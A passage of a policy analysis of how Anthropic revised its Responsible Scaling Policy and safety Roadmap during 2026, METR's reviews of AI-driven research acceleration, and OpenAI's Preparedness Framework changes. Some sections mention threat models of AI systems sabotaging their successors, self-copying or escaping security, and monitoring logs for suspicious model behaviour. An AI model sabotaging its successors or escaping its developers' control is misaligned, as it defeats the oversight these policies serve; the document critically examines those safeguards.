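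The Roadmap shows how much less this requires. One moonshot project was to simulate, at very small scale, how the company would work with isolated networks and strict physical controls. Anthropic set a deadline of 15 May 2026 for the first phase, an inventory of components and a preliminary estimate of costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September to put more effort into general security improvements. It also said it now doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". In October, Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and altered Roadmap goals, recorded that the company had built prototype environments and "broadly achieved" the project's substance, without concentrating on the physical controls. This may well be useful work, but Anthropic now plans to find out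 what the security would cost, when it had once expected to have it in place.

The second requirement concerned the risk that models would pursue goals of their own. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced that risk to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement.

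The duty now exists in two weaker forms. A new threshold called "high-stakes sabotage" covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to tamper with their successors. Anthropic recommends that any developer with such systems make a strong argument that they will not do so. It promises to describe its own models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in Risk Reports, and says it expects to meet the recommendation. It had already begun publishing sabotage risk reports voluntarily, so readers may get as much analysis as before, and about more models. However, Anthropic no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable, as an affirmative case required. It only has to state in a Risk Report what the risk is and why it thinks the benefits justify it.

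### Who may change each layer

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust, so the trust has no veto. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record in the changelog how it differs from the previous version. Because Anthropic can publish on the day itself, the public may get no advance notice. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times under these rules, with the latest revision taking effect in July 2026.

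The rules for changing the Roadmap are less strict than those for changing the policy. Anthropic must share the Roadmap with the board, the trust and all full-time staff, publish a redacted version and report whether it has met the goals. It must also discuss any changes and missed goals in the next Risk Report, but the policy doesn't name anyone who must approve a change. When Anthropic moves a requirement from the policy to the Roadmap, changes to that requirement therefore no longer need a board vote.

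The main restraint is a statement of intent in the Roadmap, where Anthropic (2026) says it "will strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute". This addresses what happened in its 2024 revision, when it failed to meet several rules and then relaxed them. But the statement is hard to enforce, because a company that misses a goal can nearly always give another reason for changing it.

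Anthropic has been unusually open about the changes. Between April and October 2026, it listed twelve dated updates to the Roadmap, including one that corrected a mistyped date. Its archive keeps the full text of each goal it has completed or meaningfully changed, so a reader can follow a single goal from start to finish.

### One goal from February to October

On 19 February 2026, Anthropic set a goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", with a target date of 1 October. Claude's Constitution is the public document in which the company explains how it wants its Claude models to behave. Under the goal, Anthropic would keep the public text consistent with the one it used internally, check a representative sample of its later-stage training data for serious conflicts with the Constitution, and systematically examine its models for signs of misalignment. It would also "thoroughly red-team"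 its arguments that the models were safe, probably by testing whether its methods could detect models it had deliberately misaligned.

On 10 July, Anthropic "clarified" the first part. It had promised to update the public Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". The 90 days would now start when it deployed a model trained on the new text, either internally or publicly. Suppose the company rewrites the Constitution on 1 January and first deploys a model trained on the new text on 1 June. Under a literal reading of the old wording, it would have to publish the new text by early April. Under the new wording, it could wait until the end of August, so the edit weakens the goal. Anthropic could reply that an update became "relevant" only when it affected a deployed model, in which case the edit changes only the wording.

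On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the goal. It reported that it had kept the Constitution up to date, assessed its models against it, and given methods for studying their internal workings an important role in those assessments. It had tested its safety arguments, but "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also run the check on training data, but stopped doing so routinely after finding nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A recent repeat of the check also found nothing new.

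The last of these is a good reason to drop a procedure, and one outsiders would support. But two rounds that found nothing don't make clear whether this check works, since a check can also find nothing because it isn't sensitive enough. Anthropic gave no reason for the shortfall in testing. It said it was retiring the goal while it reflected on which goals were most effective for alignment, and it promised to publish more about its thinking.

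That left the Roadmap of 19 October with no dated goal under its alignment heading, though one goal for monitoring internal AI development covers some of the same work. In version 3.0, Anthropic had said that Roadmaps would describe concrete plans for alignment. Later in the October Roadmap, Anthropic still included measures for upholding the Constitution among the "goals listed above". It expected to mostly achieve those goals before AI systems automate research, possibly as soon as early 2027.

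The same update reported a clear success. Anthropic had promised to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. It compared the two in 24 tests, pairing each of eight questions with each of three generations of its biological weapons filter. Its automated system beat the best human submission in 23 tests and tied in the other, and it took one or two days where the bounty had taken weeks or months. Anthropic finished almost three months early. Because this goal stated in advance what would count as success, readers can tell that Anthropic achieved it. The goal about the Constitution mostly lacked such a test, so how far Anthropic met it is still a matter of opinion.

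### The argument that rigid commitments distort safety work

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite. He had helped METR develop the original idea of these policies, wrote the Carnegie paper on if-then commitments and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Writing in a personal capacity, he argued that a binding promise about the future is only as good as the forecast behind it. If the forecast is wrong, he said, staff must keep doing work that no longer reduces much risk, they are tempted to merely satisfy the promise's wording, and their colleagues turn against safety rules in general. He wanted people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong.

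Karnofsky thought the old policy had worked well against jailbreaks. Strong protection required many departments to cooperate. Engineers had to build filters into live products, other staff had to decide on customers' requests for exemptions, and partners that sold access to Claude had to run the same filters. A public commitment gave all of them a reason to treat the work as a priority. He believed Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without the commitment, though he wasn't sure the protection was worth all the effort.

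Karnofsky found the effect on security more mixed. Anthropic worked hard on stopping large amounts of data from leaving its systems, perhaps neglecting many duller improvements. Staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard meant. Some thought it required the company to stop even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights from stealing them, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic in the time available. This disagreement supports Anthropic's claim that the 2025 footnote on insiders settled a real uncertainty, but it also shows that some staff had read the standard as strictly as Anthropic's critics did.

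For the next level, he saw no plausible way to stop state-backed attackers within about two years, except by pausing for years or releasing models to very few people. Deciding that a model had crossed the threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it, although he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. He compared the Roadmap to a runner who tries for a personal best and finishes faster than one who tries for a world record.

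Karnofsky's account is valuable first-hand evidence from someone who had pushed for the change for a year. The pressure he describes is plausible, and other companies with similar thresholds presumably feel it too. A company could relieve it by removing the consequence of crossing a threshold, but it could also let someone with no stake in the answer decide whether a model has crossed. Anthropic did only a little of the latter. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Karnofsky defended requiring review so late by arguing that few suitable reviewers exist and that an unreasonable one could do serious harm. He also said Anthropic was already trying out reviews voluntarily. But Anthropic still decides whether a model is highly capable, and deciding that it is brings in outside review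 and the competitor commitments, so some of the old pressure remains.

He also considered keeping the promise and invoking the exception when the time came. He rejected this because staff would have had two incompatible plans, and because using the exception in an unconcerned political climate would have taught other companies that they could drop commitments as soon as those became inconvenient. Williams and Freund similarly thought an honest change was better than a promise the company would not keep, and that the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small. That temptation remains, because Anthropic can make the same argument in a Risk Report.

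### What the critics objected to

Williams and Freund initially viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive as they studied it. They valued the Risk Reports most, especially because these also cover internal-only models that Anthropic judges to add significant risk. They still thought that dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, and they feared that other developers would loosen their own policies without adopting the new reporting. They also named commitments that Anthropic could have made alone with fairly little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability level. Their suggestions weaken the collective action argument, which explains why a company might refuse to pause alone but not why it would refuse to guarantee a budget.

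Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was harsher. In the first of two posts titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanked Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he said it had still broken promises that people had relied on, which would make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In the second, he objected that almost no meaningful commitment about releasing models remained, since Anthropic promises to make good arguments but judges their quality itself.

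Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on whether it had committed to pause even if its competitors did not. Karnofsky accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had, but said the policy had always allowed for rivals that did not hold to similar commitments. Critics on a web forum pointed to the Carnegie paper, in which he had written that a company would delay development if necessary, with no exception for competitors. He also warned in that paper that incomplete enforcement could put responsible developers at a disadvantage. The text of version 1.0 supports the critics, because its exception covered only an extreme emergency. Anthropic added the broad exception for competitors a year later, so people who relied on the 2023 text had good reason to think the promise was firm.

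Another forum participant distinguished between changing a policy and violating it. Anthropic followed its amendment rule in approving version 3.0, so on this view it violated nothing. That is procedurally correct, but it also shows how little the procedure protects anyone outside the company, because the same few people can remove any promise in the policy. A third participant thought the old policy had been unworkable from the start and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but should still bear the consequences of having published it.

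Chris Painter of METR also worried that danger might now grow gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Thresholds were supposed to provide that moment, but in practice they did so only inside Anthropic, which switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without convincing the wider world that the risk was high. Still, the new system could make gradual growth harder to notice. Anthropic must explain how its safeguards have changed since the previous Risk Report, and make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase the risk. Several small increases could each pass that test and still add up to a significant one. The reports must also assess the total risk, which would reveal the accumulation if Anthropic estimates it well, but the company is not required to stop at any level of total risk.

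### The exchange between Calvin and Amodei

The dispute returned in October 2026, after Anthropic's draft of an AI bill leaked and drew criticism. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that the company was still not engaging with the central issue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduced Calvin's list of nine complaints. The fifth was that version 3.0 had dropped the commitment to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. The sixth concerned a separate legal compliance document, which Calvin considered weaker than the policy.

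Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied two days later. He conceded that the company could have handled some of the matters better, but according to Mowshowitz he defended both of these changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. Constantin (2026) reported in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* that one of them was to withhold the Mythos models from general release from February until June, when stronger protections against cyberattacks were ready. In the meantime, Anthropic gave access only to a few partners in cyber defence. Amodei thought this had probably erased much of the company's lead of several months.

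The Mythos delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back a model without having promised to. Version 3.0 has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the policy didn't require the delay. If Karnofsky is right about flexibility, we should expect decisions like this one, in which a company responds to a danger that its rules failed to anticipate. But Calvin's complaint was about assurance. Anthropic chose to delay one model when it believed it was ahead, and outsiders can't tell from that choice when the company would stop next time.

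### One open rewrite or many small edits

It was much easier to hold somebody responsible for the 2026 rewrite than for earlier changes. Anthropic had taken more than five months to acknowledge that it dropped its promise to define the next safety level. In 2026, it published its reasons on the day the new policy took effect, Karnofsky took personal responsibility for much of it, and outside analysts could debate the central decision immediately. Anthropic also acted before it reached the levels that would have forced it to pause, which gave critics more time than the eight days between the insider footnote and the release of Claude Opus 4.

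Readers can check small edits against the old text, but this is much harder when everything changes at once. In the changelog, Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement. It published redlines for version 2.2 and for the revisions that followed 3.0, but listed none for 3.0. In the announcement, Anthropic did not use the word "pause" or mention that it had removed the affirmative case. Williams and Freund noticed that the policy's risk categories no longer included radiological and nuclear weapons, and found no explanation in the new text.

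A large, well-explained change can therefore hide smaller ones. A redline would have helped only a little, since it would have marked almost every line. A table showing where each old requirement had gone would have been more useful, and would have given readers the record of differences that Anthropic's own amendment rule calls for.

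## Anthropic's four revisions between April and July 2026

Anthropic revised its rewritten policy four times in less than five months. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April 2026, version 3.2 on 29 April, version 3.3 on 26 May and version 3.4 on 8 July. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed 3.4 as the current version. It published a redline for each revision, and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an entry for each.

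Most of the edits are small. In the most important ones, Anthropic twice reworded a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November 2026, it told investors that it had met this threshold.

| Version | Edit | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Defines the research threshold by the pace of AI progress, not by researchers' productivity | Rewording or weakening, depending on how one reads 3.0 |
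| 3.1 | Confirms that Anthropic may pause when no commitment requires it | Rewording |
| 3.1 | Changes how Anthropic uses staff feedback on Risk Reports | Changelog gives no direction |
| 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve reviewers, and requires regular briefings for it | Tightening |
| 3.3 | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Weakening, on one critic's reading |
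| 3.3 | Changes when Anthropic must analyse a single model between Risk Reports | Changelog gives no direction |
| 3.4 | Rules out crossing the research threshold while the overall pace is steady | Rewording or weakening, depending on how one reads 3.1 |
| 3.4 | Guarantees unredacted Risk Reports to 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Weakening |
| 3.4 | Lets a Risk Report stop at a date up to 30 days before publication | Weakening |
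| 3.4 | Requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions | Tightening |
| 3.4 | Lets several outside reviewers divide a report between them | Rewording, or weakening if one reviewer previously had to see everything |

On its version-history page, Anthropic described version 3.1 as "two minor updates" to wording that readers had found unclear. In the changelog, it listed three changes and conceded that the new threshold definition involved "some substantive changes". The version-history page didn't mention the edit about staff feedback.

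The sentence about pausing does not change what Anthropic may do, since no earlier text stopped it from pausing voluntarily. The company now promises to "strongly consider" a pause in cases outside its commitments, but "consider" is near the bottom of Zhu's ranking of verbs.

### New powers for the trust

Of the four revisions, version 3.2 most clearly tightens the policy. Anthropic must now arrange an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report if the trust asks for one, and it needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company.

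This partly fixes a weakness in version 3.0, which required outside review only after Anthropic itself had judged a model highly capable. The trust can now demand a review without waiting for that judgment. But the review may be private, and the trust still can't veto changes to the policy. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust didn't use its new power for the August 2026 Risk Report, and thought it should at least do so for the next one.

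### The threshold for novel weapons

Since version 3.3, the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons has applied to AI that can replace the "scarce human expertise" now needed to develop them. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. The AI would let this team design and deploy an agent capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need.

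Mowshowitz considered this a reasonable main scenario but worried that the new wording leaves out other routes to the same harm, such as a model greatly speeding up a team that already has its specialist. If he is right, the edit weakens the policy, because fewer models cross the threshold. The practical loss is limited, since crossing it commits Anthropic only to extending its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and to advising policymakers on specific threats.

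The definition does have one good feature, a fixed baseline. To judge what the team could do without the model, Anthropic suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. This prevents the baseline from rising with each new model, as it does when a company compares each model only with the previous one and finds a small improvement every time.

### Who reads Risk Reports and what they cover

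Before version 3.4, Anthropic had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff. It must now share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest of that staff receive a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Limiting access is normal security practice, but the policy also relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now check it against the unredacted report. The minimum of 200 also doesn't rise as the company grows.

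The new coverage date has a similar drawback. Anthropic said it wanted its reports to be thorough, which is hard if staff must add last-minute developments. It used the full 30 days allowed for its August report, which it published on the 14th and which covered its models as of 15 July. The next report isn't due until six months after publication, so a development on 16 July might not have to appear in a Risk Report until mid-February 2027, seven months later. The old rule allowed a wait of about six months. The wait is shorter in the most serious cases, because a separate rule requires Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has already analysed.

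Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on policy changes since the previous report, with headings for both revised thresholds, the coverage date, redactions and governance. The section collects edits from several versions of the policy in one place. For readers of Risk Reports, the previous report is a more useful baseline than the last version of the policy, which may be only a few weeks old.

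### How Anthropic reworded the research threshold

Version 3.0 described the threshold as AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". After publication, readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. Doubling productivity might not double the pace, because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish the same experiments.

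In version 3.1, Anthropic chose to define acceleration by the pace of capabilities. Its 2024 text supports that choice, because it defined dramatic acceleration by the growth of effective compute. The April edit therefore seems to restore an older meaning that the short phrase in 3.0 had made unclear.

But the new wording left open what Anthropic should compare the pace of progress with. Suppose AI tools contribute a great deal, but progress from other sources slows, so the overall pace stays the same. Progress is then much faster than it would be without AI, but no faster than before. In version 3.4, Anthropic decided that this case does not meet the threshold. It said the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. It also admitted that the threshold had "proven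 difficult to operationalize".

A company can now meet the threshold in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is dramatic acceleration, which has four conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects a doubled rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
- The rate is double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
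- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

The second condition also changes the baseline. Version 3.0 referred to progress between 2018 and 2024, which included slow and fast periods. The current text uses the fastest sustained period of progress without significant help from AI. That rate will usually be higher than a six-year average, so the threshold is probably harder to reach. Neither the 3.1 nor the 3.4 changelog entry mentions this change.

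### A worked example

AI progress compounds, so doubling its pace means squaring the yearly increase. Anthropic's policy gives the example of a year in which computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together increase effective compute ninefold. At double the pace, two such years of progress would happen in one, and effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

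Now suppose that 9x a year was the normal pace, but growth in computing power stops. Without AI tools, progress would be only 3x a year. The tools multiply that by 3, so the total is still 9x. AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it, because log 9 is twice log 3, but the overall trend would show no acceleration.

The table compares this steady case with one in which progress reaches 81x but would have been 9x without AI. It assumes that 9x was also the pace from 2018 to 2024.

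| Wording | Steady case: 9x, or 3x without AI | Fast case: 81x, or 9x without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0, read as researchers' productivity | Probably crossed | Probably crossed |
| 3.0, read as overall progress | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 3.1, compared with a world without AI | Crossed | Crossed |
| 3.1, compared with the past | Not crossed | Crossed |
| 3.4 | Not crossed | Crossed, if further acceleration also seems likely |

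The first row includes the word "probably" because, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research doesn't necessarily double its results. Doubling the pace of progress would therefore usually require researchers to become more than twice as productive.

The July edit in version 3.4 weakened the threshold if version 3.1 compared progress with a world without AI, because the edit then removed a whole class of cases. But if version 3.1 already compared progress with the past, the edit only clarified the threshold.

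Anthropic excludes the steady case on the grounds that other sources of progress might keep slowing down and offset whatever AI adds, which would prevent runaway acceleration. This makes sense for a threshold about runaway acceleration, but the steady case has its own dangers. AI would account for half the progress in logarithmic terms and might also be doing much of the research that the company's safety assessments depend on. If growth in computing power then recovered, yearly progress would jump from 9x to 27x without any improvement in the AI tools. Anthropic's separate threshold for AI systems in a position to sabotage its work covers some of this risk.

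### The August Risk Report

METR had already warned Anthropic against looking only for full automation. In its May review of the February Risk Report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but said the report's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

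By August, acceleration was the main issue. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). The report also disclosed an internal model called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described as more capable than the released Mythos 5. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5.

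In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that a private version was less definite. The private version's central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

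METR was right about this. When a threshold is set at two, readers need to know whether the estimate is 1.2 or 1.97, and "not yet by a factor of 2" is true of both. Anthropic had good grounds for saying it hadn't crossed the threshold, but it gave the public little idea of how close it was.

### What METR found in November

METR published two documents on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't.

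The second document was a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the team still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

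METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clearly defined answers. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

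The measured doubling depends quite heavily on the method. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

METR was more tentative about the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. The cause also affects the baseline, because a faster pace achieved without AI raises the baseline once it has lasted three model generations.

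METR's figures allow a rough check against the wording of version 3.4. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its past pace, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, it would be progressing at 1.2 times its past pace without AI, so AI would be multiplying its pace by about 1.7. On these numbers, Anthropic had roughly doubled its past pace but not the pace it would have had without AI, and version 3.4 requires both. The 80 percent is only a guess, so the calculation can't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it helps explain why informed people disagreed. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' study and thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

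Outsiders can't fully check METR's judgment either, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from both documents. METR said in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", which is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research might help others do the same. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

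### The determination in the share prospectus

Anthropic announced in the prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared the successive filings. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, the company said it had determined that the threshold had been met.

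Anthropic based the determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because an expected acceleration is enough to meet the threshold under the current wording. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page two days after the filing.

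There is a good argument for acting on expectations. By the time a faster trend shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already finished, so a rule based on the scores would come into force late. But readers must then trust a forecast, and Anthropic had redacted forecasts for future models.

### Whether the rewording delayed the determination

Excluding the steady case in July doesn't seem to have affected the outcome, because Anthropic's overall pace had risen. If METR's figures are roughly right, Anthropic came closest to meeting the comparison with the past. The edit may even have made the determination easier to reach by settling what the company had to measure.

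The April edit could have caused some delay. If Anthropic had kept the productivity reading, an estimate of just under two for progress would suggest that it had crossed the threshold by mid-July, about four months before it said so. But its 2024 definition gives little support to that reading, and outside readers had asked for the clarification. The change of baseline may also have caused a delay, though it is hard for outsiders to judge how long.

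The timing of the July revision is somewhat suspicious, because version 3.4 took effect one week before the date by which METR thinks Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz found the new research wording harder to follow but acceptable. More broadly, he objected that he now expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He accepted that companies must sometimes loosen their rules, but wanted a much higher bar for doing so when a decision is close. Anthropic did declare the threshold met a few months later, based on a forecast, although it could have waited for clearer data. The rewordings seem to have made the threshold more usable, but they may have delayed that declaration.

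The February rewrite had a larger effect, because it turned the strict security and alignment standards that Anthropic had expected to require at this threshold into recommendations. That probably made the determination easier to announce, since doing so no longer risked halting the company's work.

### What followed

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to several safety projects. It plans to pursue ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically and develop better ways to find jailbreaks than its bug bounty. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats or suspicious behaviour by people and models. It must report on this work in its Risk Reports.

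Much of this was already under way. Anthropic had declared the jailbreak goal and two security projects complete in October. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes the second project, in which it built a system that checks whether a model's answers come from the expected weights, which would help reveal tampering. Anthropic had retired its goal for alignment assessments three weeks before the determination, so one of the measures the threshold calls for no longer had a deadline.

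The stronger consequences depend on whether Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, which it defines as one it concludes has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold because of its expected progress, without naming any model that had crossed it. It could therefore argue that the rule requiring outside review doesn't yet apply. The commitments about competitors are broader because they also cover highly capable models that Anthropic will "imminently develop", though they require a delay in only two scenarios. In its filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would publish further reports.

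## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has revised its safety policy much less often than Anthropic. It published the Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on 15 April 2025. It announced another rewrite in August 2026, but no third version seems to have appeared by late November. Much of the change has come instead from how OpenAI interpreted version 2 and from practices it announced in blog posts.

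### From the beta to version 2

In the beta version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction, and model autonomy, which covered a model's ability to copy itself, escape or do AI research. It rated each risk low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that rating was high or lower.

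Version 2 has two levels, High and Critical, which describe what a model can do before any safeguards. The table classifies the main changes clause by clause.

| Clause | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Classification | In the changelog? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Weakening | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Under research | Weakening | Yes |
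| Self-copying and escape | Tracked | Under research | Weakening | Yes |
| Fine-tuned models | Tested for each kind of misuse | Tested, for example, "if the weights will be released" | Weakening | No |
| Tests during training | At every doubling of effective compute | At a checkpoint, if forecasts justify it | Weakening | No |
| Release | Medium risk or lower, with safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mixed | Yes |
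| Outside audits | Promised | Outside testing if OpenAI thinks it warranted and feasible | Weakening | No |
| Safety drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | None | Weakening | Yes |
| Rivals' conduct | No exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards on conditions | Weakening | As a clarification |
| Critical threshold for cyberattacks | Exploits "across all software projects" | Exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tightening | No |
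| Misaligned models used inside OpenAI | Evidence of alignment at the critical level | Safeguards from the High level for cyberattacks | Tightening | In general terms |

The change to the cyber threshold is the clearest case of an edit that made the policy stricter. The old threshold required a model to be able to break into all software. Hardly any model could do that, so even a very dangerous one might never reach the threshold. The new threshold is lower and easier to test.

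Version 2 of the framework loosened the thresholds for biology. The beta rated a model High if it helped an expert create any novel threat. Version 2 counts such help only at the Critical level, and only if the threat is "highly dangerous". Enabling anyone to make a known weapon no longer makes a model Critical. However, OpenAI added a fixed baseline, judging how much a model helps novices against the tools available in 2021.

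OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The company now tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Those criteria largely determined how OpenAI would handle persuasion. In the beta, a model rated high if it was as persuasive as someone who could change a whole country's views, and OpenAI warned that such a model could dramatically affect elections. But a manipulated election causes no obvious deaths or financial losses. OpenAI argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions. It said it would rely on its Model Spec (its public rules for model behavior), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations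 of misuse. These measures may well catch propagandists, but none requires OpenAI to withhold a model for being too persuasive.

The case for moving nuclear risks is stronger. OpenAI pointed out that much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so it can't fully study the danger on its own, and that building a bomb also requires fissile material.

OpenAI's decision to stop fully tracking self-copying is harder to defend. Under the beta version of the framework, a model that could escape OpenAI's existing security counted as critical, and the company had to reduce the risk before developing it further. OpenAI now says it will study this ability and may track it again later. It thought the threat models were too immature for full tracking, which is a reasonable view of the science, but it could have kept the old rule in force while the research continued.

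### The tests that OpenAI stopped promising

In the beta, OpenAI promised to fine-tune its models (train them further on a narrow subject) for each kind of misuse and test them without safeguards. In version 2, it matches its testing methods to the access it expects attackers to have, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. OpenAI keeps the weights of its most capable models private, so the new wording rarely requires it to run these tests.

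Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the list of changes didn't mention this and accused the company of quietly reducing its safety commitments. But he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the framework.

A sensible argument for the narrower rule is that testing a retrained model overstates what outsiders can do if they can't retrain it themselves. OpenAI also still promises to test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, and it says that letting customers fine-tune a model can require a new assessment. But a thief who steals the weights can fine-tune them, and version 2 requires strong security because of that risk. Testing a version that almost never refuses doesn't show how much more capable fine-tuning could make the model.

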